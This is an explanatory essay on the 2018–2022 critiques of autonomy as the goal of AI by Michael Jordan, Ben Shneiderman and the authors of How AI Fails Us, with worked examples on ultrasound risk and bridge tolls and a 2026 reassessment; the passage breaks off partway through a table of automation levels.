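# Human-centered and intelligent-infrastructure critiques of autonomy as the goal of AI, 2018–2022

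## What did these critics mean by autonomy, and who were they?

Between 2018 and 2022 several prominent computer scientists, later joined by economists and social scientists, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) research was wrong to aim for autonomy, roughly a machine's capacity to pursue a task without human input. Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted engineers to build "intelligent infrastructure", his name for a web of computation, data and physical things that makes human environments safer and more supportive. Ben Shneiderman, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland, wanted highly automated systems that leave people in control. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) rejected autonomy as an account of intelligence. Jordan was one of its seven authors, along with the economist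 Daron Acemoglu and the political theorist Danielle Allen.

Augmentation, infrastructure and human control are three different proposals, though readers tend to group them together. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), for example, presents Shneiderman's work as the most forceful modern version of augmentation, the older program of using computers to extend what people can think and do. But a system can satisfy one proposal while failing another. A diagnostic program might make a doctor more accurate although the doctor cannot see or change how it works, which is augmentation with little control. A network that steers ambulances through a city might save lives without making any one person cleverer or giving the drivers much say. Passengers control an elevator, but it doesn't extend their intellect.

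### AI as the building of agents

By 2018, textbooks commonly defined AI in terms of agents. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard university text, defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions. The third edition, current in 2018, kept this definition. A percept is whatever the system takes in through its sensors or inputs. Formally, an agent implements a function from the sequence of percepts so far to an action. A spam filter is an agent in this sense, because its percept is an arriving email and its action is to move the email or leave it alone. The preface to another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has much the same definition.

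This definition doesn't require the machine to resemble a person. Russell and Norvig sort earlier definitions by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether the standard is human performance or rationality (doing the right thing, given what the system knows). They build their own book around rational action. The definition also doesn't specify who picks the agent's goal or who can switch the agent off. It omits people's role, but doesn't make doing without people a goal.

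The leading labs were more specific. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported on April 10, 2018 that OpenAI had a new charter. In it, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Siddarth and colleagues compare this with a slogan from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else", and Yann LeCun's goal for Facebook's AI lab, "Human-level AI". They find a commitment to autonomy in all three, but concede that it is most explicit in OpenAI's wording and least visible in LeCun's. Their reading of Hassabis looks like a stretch, because they take the slogan to mean that the intelligence will do the solving itself, while "use that" leaves room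 for a person to use it.

OpenAI's own wording changed. In *The OpenAI Mission*, which explained a new corporate structure, founders Brockman and Sutskever defined AGI as "automated systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, leaving out the words "highly autonomous". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission without defining AGI and used the word "autonomy" only for something OpenAI wants to give its users. It would be rash to infer a change of aim from this wording, because Altman still writes of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible.

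### Three things people call autonomy

Much of the argument turns on a word with at least three meanings.

One meaning of autonomy is unsupervised operation, in which a system carries out its task with nobody watching or approving the steps, as a pacemaker does. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, groups pacemakers with airbags, anti-lock brakes and implantable defibrillators, devices that must act faster than a person could intervene.

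Autonomy can also mean choosing one's own goals. A research system with a laboratory and a budget would be autonomous in this sense if it decided for itself which disease was worth curing, or decided to study something else instead. A system that works unsupervised on a goal a person gave it is autonomous only in the sense that it operates without supervision.

The last meaning is replacing a person in a job. A driverless taxi does this, but the passenger still picks the destination, so the car doesn't choose its own goal. People may also still supervise the car. Shneiderman expects cars to need less control from drivers over time, with staff in regional centers overseeing thousands of vehicles somewhat as air-traffic controllers do.

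The pacemaker is autonomous only in the sense that it operates unsupervised. The cardiologist chose its settings, and it cannot choose a different goal. It also put no one out of work, because beating a patient's heart was never anyone's job. Anyone who says "autonomous systems are dangerous" or "autonomous systems take jobs" must therefore be using "autonomous" in a sense that doesn't apply to a pacemaker.

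The critics did not always separate these three senses of autonomy. Siddarth and colleagues define it as independence from "human input and oversight", which is mostly unsupervised operation, but their economic complaint is about replacement. They also argue that autonomous systems are especially prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people meant it to measure once someone optimizes it hard. That worry concerns systems that pursue ambitious goals under few constraints, and it applies even when a person chose the goal. Shneiderman writes "automation/autonomy" through much of his 2020 draft, as if the two were one quantity, and his examples nearly all concern whether an operator can see and override what a machine is doing. Jordan's target is the imitation of human minds, which is closest to the replacement sense. OpenAI's founders could drop "highly autonomous"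 and leave their definition otherwise intact, because it rested mainly on outperforming people at paid work.

### The older split

The disagreement is about as old as the field. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics in the 1940s. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes it as the science of control and communication in animals and machines, or "the art of steersmanship". John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which was based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence. More recently, Brockman and Sutskever quote McCarthy's conjecture as the founding vision of AI, while Siddarth and colleagues trace their own position back to Wiener.

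In their telling, Wiener warned early against the habits of thought that AI researchers would adopt, and Ashby, an English psychiatrist, coined the phrase "amplifying intelligence" for a vision in which machines complement people. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart then turned that vision into working technology. This outline is fair, but they date Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* to 1954, the year of the revised edition, while also placing it five years before McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence". The first edition came out in 1950. More importantly, Licklider was less committed to this vision than they suggest.

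Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his title from biology. The fig tree needs a particular wasp to pollinate it and the wasp's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither manages without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers coupled about that closely. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. His evidence was a study with one subject, himself. In 1957 he kept track of his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion he needed to compare six experiments that each used a different measure of speech-to-noise ratio. Converting the figures took hours, and seeing the answer took seconds. (He hoped his habits were not typical and feared that they were.)

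Yet Licklider accepted that machine intelligence could become autonomous. He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions in due course, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He proposed symbiosis for the interim. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking by themselves around 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He qualified even his rule that people set the goals with "at least in the early years". His argument was about timing, so it does not support the much stronger claim by Siddarth and colleagues that autonomy misdescribes intelligence at any date.

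Engelbart (1962) fits better. *Augmenting Human Intellect*, his report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve the trained person together with their tools, language and methods. In his example, an architect works at a screen with a computer that Engelbart called the "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside, changes the walls, and asks to see it from the road. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare at passing drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

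Siddarth and colleagues portray Engelbart's project as a deliberate rival to early AI. At the start of his report, however, Engelbart justifies it by saying that the complexity of human problems was growing even faster than population and economic output, and that solutions were increasingly urgent. Six years later, he and his team gave the first public demonstration of many elements of personal computing, including windows and the mouse.

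### Shneiderman against Maes, 1997

Shneiderman had been arguing about delegation to machines for more than twenty years before his first paper on human-centered AI. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of them, issued a press release presenting the debate as direct manipulation against intelligent software agents. The edited transcript, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), shows that their views were closer than the press release suggested.

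Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders, arranged by age and by how long officials took to settle on a treatment plan. Odd lines ran across it, and his team suspected a bug, but clicking on them revealed young people whom police in one county had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. He cared most about responsibility, and believed that users who feel in control of a system will answer for what they do with it.

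Maes replied that nobody could lay out the World Wide Web on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. By a software agent she meant a program that knows a user's habits, takes initiative, adapts, and keeps running while the user does other things. One of her agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out on price until two months were nearly up. Kasbah then haggled unsupervised, but the student had set the goal, the minimum price and the deadline.

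Both made concessions. Maes called the two approaches complementary and said users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms working out of sight, provided that what the user saw stayed predictable. He also said he favored more automation so long as it preserved users' sense of control and their responsibility, so he already held most of his 2020 position. When an audience member then asked what he disliked about agents, he objected mainly to the language, saying that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" blurs who is to blame when software fails and lets designers neglect the interface.

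Maes was willing to give up control over the details of a job if someone else did it tolerably well, as she did with her car mechanic. Shneiderman was much warier of doing so. They also had different uses in mind. When a questioner asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had kept to tasks where errors do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped. Neither discussed highly capable agents doing serious work.

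### The main texts, 2018–2022

None of these critics wanted less computing. Siddarth and colleagues write that the danger lies in the race to exceed human capabilities, and that many of the techniques it produced are useful. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, an online guide to his writings, calls the emulation of human behavior a valuable scientific goal. He objects to designers applying its lessons to products, where users would do better with something comprehensible and predictable.

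- April 2018: Jordan's essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He wanted an engineering discipline for intelligent infrastructure in place of the pursuit of human-like minds.
- February 2020: Shneiderman's draft *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy*. He wanted designers to seek high automation and high human control together, and he counted Jordan as an ally.
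- August 2021: Shneiderman's article *Responsible AI: Bridging from Ethics to Practice*. He wanted organizations to turn ethical principles into working habits.
- December 2021: *How AI Fails Us*. Siddarth and colleagues wanted funders to move money from centralized, autonomous general intelligence to many approaches that support human cooperation, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as models. They also said that they disagreed among themselves on many things.
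- February 2022: Shneiderman's book on human-centered AI, from Oxford University Press. He wanted technologies that amplify people's abilities rather than replace the people.

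## Why did Michael Jordan prefer intelligent infrastructure to imitating people?

Jordan opened his 2018 essay with an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus and told the couple that they were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, would settle the question, but the procedure killed roughly 1 fetus in 300.

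Jordan is a statistician, and he went to find out where these numbers came from. Researchers in the UK had shown a decade earlier that the spots, a buildup of calcium, predicted Down syndrome. But the machine that scanned his wife had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one they had used. He went back and told the geneticist that the spots were probably noise. She said that explained why diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis and had a healthy girl. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reprints the whole story.

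The girl's being born healthy is weak evidence that Jordan was right, since 19 out of 20 such babies would not have Down syndrome even if the geneticist's figure were correct. The change of machine is better evidence, and a short calculation shows how much that can matter.

### The same spots on two scanners

Jordan gave no error rates for either machine, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 1 fetus in 400 has Down syndrome, and that the older scanner shows spots in 21 percent of affected fetuses and 1 percent of unaffected ones. The ratio of those two rates, 21, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the scan:

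odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/399 × 21 = 1/19

Odds of 1 to 19 are a probability of 1 in 20, which is what the geneticist told them. Now suppose that the newer scanner still shows spots in 21 percent of affected fetuses, but picks up harmless specks in ten times as many unaffected ones, or 10 percent. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.1 and the risk to about 1 in 190. (A sharper machine would presumably find harmless specks in some affected fetuses as well. Allowing for that at the same rate gives about 1 in 140.)

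In 40,000 pregnancies, the two scanners would compare like this:

| | Older scanner | Newer scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots | 21 | 21 |
| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 399 | 3,990 |
| Risk of Down syndrome, given spots | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 190 |
| Fetuses lost if every woman with spots has amniocentesis | 1.4 | 13.4 |

With the older scanner, doctors find 15 cases for every fetus that the procedure kills. With the newer one they find fewer than two.

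The UK researchers may have been right about their own machine, and the geneticist repeated their result accurately. The problem came from applying the number at a different hospital, in a different decade, without any record of the conditions under which it held. Database researchers call that record provenance. Jordan uses the word broadly to cover where data came from, what people inferred from it, and how far those inferences apply to the case at hand.

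A medical system that tracked provenance would store the likelihood ratio with the scanner's resolution and raise an alarm when a hospital bought a new scanner. A person or program could also catch the problem without any information about the scanners by counting the scans with spots, since on the figures above their share of all scans jumps from about 1 percent to 10 percent.

Jordan estimates that many thousands of people worldwide received the same diagnosis that day, that many of them chose amniocentesis, and that some babies died needlessly. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not show it, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But the mechanism he describes is sound, and it does not depend on whether a computer can think.

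### Imitation, augmentation and infrastructure

Jordan thought that people were using "AI" as a label for three different undertakings.

**Human-imitative AI** is the 1950s aspiration to build an entity that has human-level intelligence and seems to be one of us mentally, if not physically. **Intelligence augmentation (IA)** uses computers to extend human abilities, much as Engelbart understood augmentation. For example, a search engine extends memory, and a translation program lets people talk across languages. **Intelligent infrastructure (II)** is the web of computation, data and physical things that Jordan wanted engineers to build.

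His main example of II was the medical system that his family had needed. Data would flow between doctors and devices in and around people's bodies, and the system would combine it with DNA, blood tests, the environment and the scientific literature. It would link patients so that what doctors learned from one could help treat others. It would also keep track of relevance and reliability, somewhat as banks keep track of payments.

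Jordan listed technical problems raised by such a system that researchers in human-imitative AI had not made central to their work. The system has to manage knowledge that is stored in many places, changes quickly and contains contradictions, as when one hospital has a patient's allergy on file and another doesn't. It has to divide decisions between distant data centers and nearby devices, because an insulin pump can't always wait for an answer from the cloud. It has to serve people with rare conditions, about whom there is little data, as well as people with common ones. Hospitals and companies that compete with each other have to share data. The people who supply the data need a reason to do so, so the system's designers also have to consider prices and incentives.

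Jordan argued that none of this looks much like a mind. He compared the situation to the centuries when people put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed. Some of these structures collapsed, and builders learned the principles partly from those failures.

### The argument by premises

Jordan did not set out his argument formally, but it has three premises:

- Success at human-imitative AI has been limited, and the goal is a long way off.
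- Success at human-imitative AI would not be sufficient to solve the problems of IA and II.
- Success at human-imitative AI is not necessary to solve them.

Jordan concluded that engineers should work directly on intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure and stop treating imitating people as the main goal of information technology.

Jordan relied partly on history to argue that imitating people had had limited success. Google, Amazon and Netflix grew large through achievements in areas such as search, fraud detection and recommendations, which came from statistics, control theory and pattern recognition. Those subjects were close to Wiener's cybernetics, whereas McCarthy had put his hopes in logic. So in Jordan's account, Wiener's program won but came to be known by McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". In his rejoinder to his commentators, Jordan guessed that the public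 relations department of a California company had started calling machine learning "AI" because it sounded better.

Jordan used traffic to argue that imitating people would not be sufficient. A car that drives as well as a person still has to fit into a transportation system, which he expected to look more like air-traffic control than today's collection of inattentive drivers, who mostly look straight ahead. Building that system would require solving coordination problems that no driver, human or artificial, solves alone.

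Jordan questioned whether building intelligent infrastructure required imitating people first. He asked whether chemical engineers should have begun by creating an artificial chemist, who would then have worked out how to build a chemical factory. Chemical engineers did not begin that way, nor did civil engineers begin with an artificial bricklayer.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all three premises are true. Something can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal and still be the best way to pursue it. Scholarships, for example, are neither necessary nor sufficient for getting poor students through university, but they help a great deal. Jordan needed to show that a year of work on infrastructure would bring more benefit than a year of work on imitation. The premise about limited success provides most of the support for this claim. Someone who wants a factory should start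 building it now if artificial chemists are a century away, but if they are five years away, it might make sense to wait, or at least to leave some of the design to them.

In the rejoinder, Jordan called the study of the brain one of the grandest challenges in science and human-imitative AI "equally grand and worthy", but he objected to treating human-imitative AI as the standard for everything else.

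### The commentators

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Jordan's essay in 2019 with eleven commentaries, most of them friendly. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, agreed that the data-focused fields needed an engineering discipline and that systems should work as their makers claim. But Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, thought that Jordan had left out a lesson from history and a crucial part of the engineering challenge. Jordan took the history to be the old dispute between AI and human-computer interaction, in which Shneiderman and Maes had taken part. He declined to join either camp because, he said, neither had shown much interest in statistics or optimization, his own fields. That reason fits his career, but it does little to answer the view that engineers can learn from the dispute.

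Jordan liked the statistician David Donoho's phrase "recycled intelligence". People record what they do on a task, and a machine reuses the record to make new decisions. The machine can score as well as a person, or better, because it doesn't get tired. Donoho warned that it can also be systematically wrong, and gave the example of a spelling checker, which introduces about as many memorable errors as it removes for a careful speller. The ultrasound is another example of recycled intelligence, since the hospital reused a judgment that researchers had formed about other images.

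Donoho also denied that recycled intelligence augments anybody, because it adds nothing to the range of things humans can already do. This conflicts with Jordan's view that translation programs are a form of augmentation. A program that learned from human translators does nothing that humans collectively could not do, but it does let a particular person read a letter in Korean. Jordan and Donoho can both be right if Jordan takes augmentation to mean extending what an individual can do and Donoho takes it to mean extending what the species can do.

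Andrew Lo, a financial economist, wrote that modern AI was too powerful to entrust to "the likes of Homo sapiens", whose instincts evolved for the Ice Age. He wanted researchers to model human lapses and design systems that correct for them. Jordan agreed about the lapses but replied that Lo was just describing intelligence augmentation (IA), and suggested calling it "stupidity mitigation". He also doubted that modeling people's errors was the best way to avoid them.

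Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, stressed the part that industry plays. Jordan granted that it was essential and even revolutionary, then complained about companies that promise AI will fix a problem when the cause of the problem is their business model. ("Yes, I have that company in mind," he added, without naming it.)

Brendan McCord raised the most fundamental objection. He asked what researchers should take as their guide if not the brain, and found it very hard to imagine what other intelligence there could be.

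Jordan explained his preference with a story about Martian computer scientists who look to Earth for ideas. They notice brains, but can't work out how a hundred billion cells produce thought. They also notice that in any city, nearly every restaurant has the ingredients for nearly every dish on its menu, day after day. No one is in charge. Grocers, farmers, drivers and cooks each know only a small part of what is going on and make local decisions. The arrangement adapts to bad weather, works in villages and capitals, and has run for thousands of years. The Martians conclude that markets are intelligent, and that their principles are less mysterious than those of the brain.

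One could object that the Martians shouldn't count a market as a form of intelligence separate from the brain, because a market is made of brains. Without cooks who notice when fish smells off, the supply of good fish would suffer. Jordan replied that many decisions in a market require very little thought from the person making them, so engineers can automate those and concentrate on the market as a whole. "Intelligent" is also a debatable word for a market, since an ant colony is adaptive, robust and very old too. But Jordan's argument doesn't depend on the word, because he needs only a source of design principles other than the brain, and economists have long been working out how prices and incentives behave.

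### A thousand drivers and a bridge

Jordan's example was an app that recommends routes to the airport. If a few people use it, it helps them, but if everyone does, it sends them all down the same road and creates a jam.

Suppose 1,000 drivers want to get to the airport. They can cross a bridge, which takes 10 + x/50 minutes when x drivers use it, or take a longer road, which always takes 25 minutes. An app that calculates routes using the empty bridge's time of 10 minutes sends everyone over the bridge. The trip then takes 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes, so every driver would have been better off ignoring the app and taking the longer road.

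If the drivers see the jam and choose for themselves, they move to the road until neither route is faster. That happens when 10 + x/50 = 25, with 750 drivers on the bridge. Everyone then takes 25 minutes, which is better than 30, but the bridge saves nobody any time because crowding has cancelled its advantage over the road.

The best arrangement puts fewer drivers on the bridge. Total travel time is

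x(10 + x/50) + 25(1,000 − x)

and it is lowest at x = 375. Those 375 drivers take 17.5 minutes, the other 625 take 25, and the average is about 22.2. Left alone, the drivers don't settle there, because anyone on the road can save 7.5 minutes by switching to the bridge and doesn't bear the cost of slowing everyone else down. A toll worth 7.5 minutes of a driver's time removes the temptation.

So far, the app could do equally well by picking 375 drivers at random and letting only them onto the bridge. The average would be the same 22.2 minutes. But a price also sorts drivers by how much they would pay to save time. Suppose that 375 of the drivers are in a hurry and would pay $1 to save a minute, while the rest would pay 20 cents. Random selection produces total savings worth about $1,400. A $3 toll puts exactly the hurried drivers on the bridge, since the 7.5 minutes saved are worth $7.50 to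 them and only $1.50 to the others, and the total savings are worth about $2,800.

Jordan wrote that technology companies assume computers should figure out what users want by collecting data about them. He called this absurd for most decisions in the real world. No company can gather enough data to know that a certain driver overslept this morning, and most people wouldn't want it to try. He preferred a two-way market in which street segments bid for drivers and each driver decides on the spot how much a faster trip is worth.

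Charging a toll has two problems. If all drivers value their time equally, the toll leaves them no better off, because those who use the bridge pay as much as the time they save is worth to them. The gain is the toll revenue, so it matters who receives it. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth as well as urgency. A cleaner who is late for a shift may need the bridge more than an executive who is in less of a hurry, yet be less willing to pay the toll. Jordan may have had this in mind when he wrote that drivers would pay "in some currency", which leaves room for something like an equal monthly allowance of credits. He also said that markets need regulation, and compared them with gravity, which civil engineers have to use but which sometimes makes bridges collapse.

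The example also supports his claim about sufficiency better than his own remarks on self-driving cars do. If all 1,000 cars had flawless drivers, each looking for the fastest route, and there were no toll, 750 of them would take the bridge and the trip would still take 25 minutes.

### From infrastructure to markets

Over the next few years, economics became a larger part of Jordan's program. In a 2021 profile in The Institute, a publication of the engineering society IEEE, he described research in which agents learn their preferences by experiment while market mechanisms give them reasons to collect useful data. Jordan (2025) combined these ideas in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*. By then, large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by predicting it, had made imitating people look much closer than it had in 2018.

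Jordan wrote that an LLM is "equally well understood" as a collective artifact, and he did not accept that LLMs were minds in the making. A person who uses one deals indirectly with the vast number of people who wrote its training text. Where those people agree, the model can turn their agreement into useful abstractions, which strengthens the impression that the user is talking to somebody. Jordan thought it just as reasonable to compare an LLM to a culture, since cultures also store stories and opinions and even have personalities.

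The paper mainly criticizes the rest of the field for treating intelligence as something inside one head. Jordan illustrates the alternative with mice. A mouse in a maze learns that the left branch has food twice as often as the right. To eat as often as possible, it should always go left, where it would find food two times in three. Real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time, so they find food about five times in nine. This is worse for a mouse alone but can be better for a group. If all the mice go left, the food on the right goes to waste, but if each goes left with probability two-thirds, they divide themselves in proportion to the food. They solve the same problem the drivers face, without a toll. Jordan takes this explanation of the mice's behavior from a 2011 paper by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, who had also commented on his essay, and calls it appealing rather than settled.

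Much of the paper concerns markets that nobody has designed properly. In recorded music, listeners pay a platform or watch its advertisements, and the platform has little reason to pass the money on to musicians. Jordan proposes adding brands that need songs for their products as a third party. A recommendation system matches a brand with a song, the brand pays the musician at that moment, and other brands can see how audiences respond. United Masters works this way. Jordan sits on the company's board and advised on the design, and he reports that it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and created jobs. He does not report what the musicians earn, so it is unclear how many make a living this way.

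Personal data is a harder case. Suppose a payment company learns from its customers' purchases and sells what it learns to market researchers. The customers lose privacy and get nothing for it, so some of them leave. The company could promise to add random noise to the data before selling it. That attracts customers, but the researchers pay less for noisy data. How much noise the company chooses depends on how customers and buyers will respond, and Jordan and his colleagues solve for the point at which nobody wants to change what they are doing. In a May 2026 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, he said that a regulator could use such a model to ask whether a legal minimum of privacy would make everyone, taken together, better off.

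Safety regulation is the most developed of these examples. An agency might test self-driving cars before they go on sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, and an unsafe car might have a 5 percent chance of passing (the numbers here are illustrative). A statistician might accept that error rate, but if approval is worth $1 billion and an application costs $10 million, a company that knows its car is unsafe still expects to collect $50 million by applying. Companies will therefore submit unsafe cars, and some will pass.

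The remedy is a contract that makes bad applications unprofitable. The company pays a fee, and the agency caps its earnings from the car at the fee multiplied by an e-value calculated from the tests. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the car is unsafe. A company with an unsafe car can therefore expect to get back no more than it paid, while a company with a safe car can expect much more. The agency doesn't have to know what the company knows, because the company acts on that knowledge when it decides whether to apply. The contract works only if the agency can enforce the cap and the test conditions resemble those on the roads where the cars will drive.

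Jordan ends the paper by returning to chemical engineering. Chemical and electrical engineers learned to build large systems out of parts they could understand, test and replace, and they had Schrödinger's and Maxwell's equations to work from. People who build AI have nothing comparable, and Jordan writes that "we are winging it."

### The premises in 2026

Jordan predicted in his essay that IA would remain essential because, for the foreseeable future, computers would not match people's ability "to reason abstractly about real-world situations". The Institute repeated this prediction in 2021, along with his view that the systems of the time did no high-level reasoning and did not form or pursue long-term goals.

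The part about abstract reasoning is now out of date. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are for computers, on which theorists had built many results. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came in a form a computer could check, and that other researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the core of its own refutation with no human input. The following month OpenAI released solutions to what the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in her field, and AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

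These proofs are hard to describe as recycled intelligence. Mathematicians had left no record of the answers to recycle. (Jordan had already noted in 2019 that Donoho's phrase did not cover everything, since the Go program AlphaGo learned by trial and error in a simulator.)

In the May 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan said that AI would make mathematicians faster but would not put them out of business. That could still turn out to be right, because it is a claim about jobs, but it is no longer much of a guide to what the machines can do. He also conceded that LLMs had more or less solved the old problem of AI, if it is defined narrowly by the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In 2019 he had expected companies to announce this as a publicity stunt.

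His phrase "real-world situations" may not cover theorems. Protein design fits it better, and also bears on the artificial chemist. OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins from these designs showed evidence of binding to all five of the researchers' chosen targets. Specialized programs supplied sequences and helped pick candidates. UA.News, summarizing a report in *Nature*, reported that about 11 percent of the designs bound.

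This doesn't refute Jordan's claim that imitation is unnecessary, because specialized models were already designing proteins. But it weakens his joke about the artificial chemist, which was about getting things in the wrong order. Developers built general-purpose models first, and those models turned out to be able to do some of the chemist's work. The case for waiting for the artificial chemist is also unproven, since a molecule that binds to its target is still a long way from a drug, let alone from a factory that makes the drug.

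Jordan's argument from history has also weakened. In 2018 he could say that the useful advances had come from people who weren't trying to build a mind. But the laboratories behind the results of 2026 had said for years that they were trying to build something at least as capable as a person. Jordan fairly replies in the 2025 paper that their methods came from machine learning and statistics. Still, that goal attracted the money and set the direction of the work, and it's hard to argue that it kept the laboratories from producing anything useful.

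Jordan's claim that imitating human intelligence would not be sufficient to solve infrastructure problems has held up best. Putting a system that can prove theorems in a car will not by itself shorten the queue for a bridge. The system might well work out the toll if asked, but people would still have to agree to charge one and decide who gets the money.

Jordan's concern with provenance also remains valid. In the interview he described a test of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. His group wanted to know whether proteins with a certain kind of fluctuation were also more likely to be active in the cell. There were too few laboratory structures to tell. Using 200 million predicted structures gave a very precise estimate, but it was far from the true value, which lay outside the margin of error. He suspects that AlphaFold's training data included few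 such proteins. As with the ultrasound, a good instrument gave misleading results when used for a purpose its makers had not considered.

The group's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small number of real measurements to correct a large number of predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 30 percent of all proteins have some property. It also predicts 30 percent for a sample of 1,000 proteins, but laboratory measurements show that the true figure for the sample is 24 percent. The method lowers the overall estimate by six points and widens the margin of error because the correction is based on only 1,000 proteins. A hospital could do something similar with a new scanner.

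Jordan also said that models like AlphaFold will perform worst on new questions, which are the ones scientists ask. That autumn's mathematical results are evidence against this as a general rule. But a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas OpenAI could find out which of its proteins would bind only by testing them in a laboratory, and most of them didn't.

### How much control did he want people to have?

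Jordan's ultrasound story suggests that he was not advocating human control, although he criticized the pursuit of humanlike machines and later helped write *How AI Fails Us*. He had traced the provenance of the 1-in-20 figure himself, and he wrote that a trained person could do such work case by case. But he wanted a planetary-scale medical system that would do it without such detailed human oversight. Much of his infrastructure would therefore be autonomous, in the sense that it would run unsupervised.

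Jordan has kept to this view. When the interviewer from Machine Learning Street Talk raised the risks of software that acts without direct supervision, he answered "yes and no" and gave the example of airplanes. He said crashes used to be common but became rare because autopilots now do most of the flying and pilots step in when necessary. He favored a similar system for cars, with a lot of autonomy and some human involvement. He thought putting a superintelligence behind the wheel was a dumb way to think about the problem, because a better driver would leave the traffic unchanged.

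Jordan also does not think that people need to understand how these systems work inside. Around 2000 he visited Amazon, where machine learning was already predicting which ships would run late in the Indian Ocean. No one could follow everything in the supply chain, and he saw no need for anyone to, as long as the predictions were good enough to plan around. This confidence depends on the whole system behaving as predictably as its parts, which networks of automated systems do not always do.

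Jordan wants people to keep a say over their own part in a system. A driver, for example, decides whether to pay to use a bridge but doesn't run the traffic system. If a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, Jordan would show the applicant 50 people whom the model classes as similar, some of whom got the loan, rather than the model's internal workings. The applicant could then see how they differ from the people who got the loan, and perhaps change that before applying again.

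## How can a system have high automation and high human control at once?

Shneiderman argued for more human control than Jordan did. He thought that the people who use or supervise a machine should be able to see what it is doing, change it and stop it, and that this didn't require less automation.

One of Shneiderman's examples of high automation with high human control is the phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus, and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. But users can see the picture on the screen before they take it, and they can zoom in or turn off the flash. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person standing behind it, they can touch the person on the screen to correct the focus.

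Few people would be surprised that a camera can combine high automation with high human control, but that combination doesn't fit the scales engineers had used since the 1970s to describe automation.

### The scales that Shneiderman attacked

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote a report on controlling underwater robots, in which they listed ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer. Shneiderman called the list "mind-limiting". Here is each level, with what it leaves for the person:

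| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
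| 6 | Acts after a delay | Can veto the action before time runs out |
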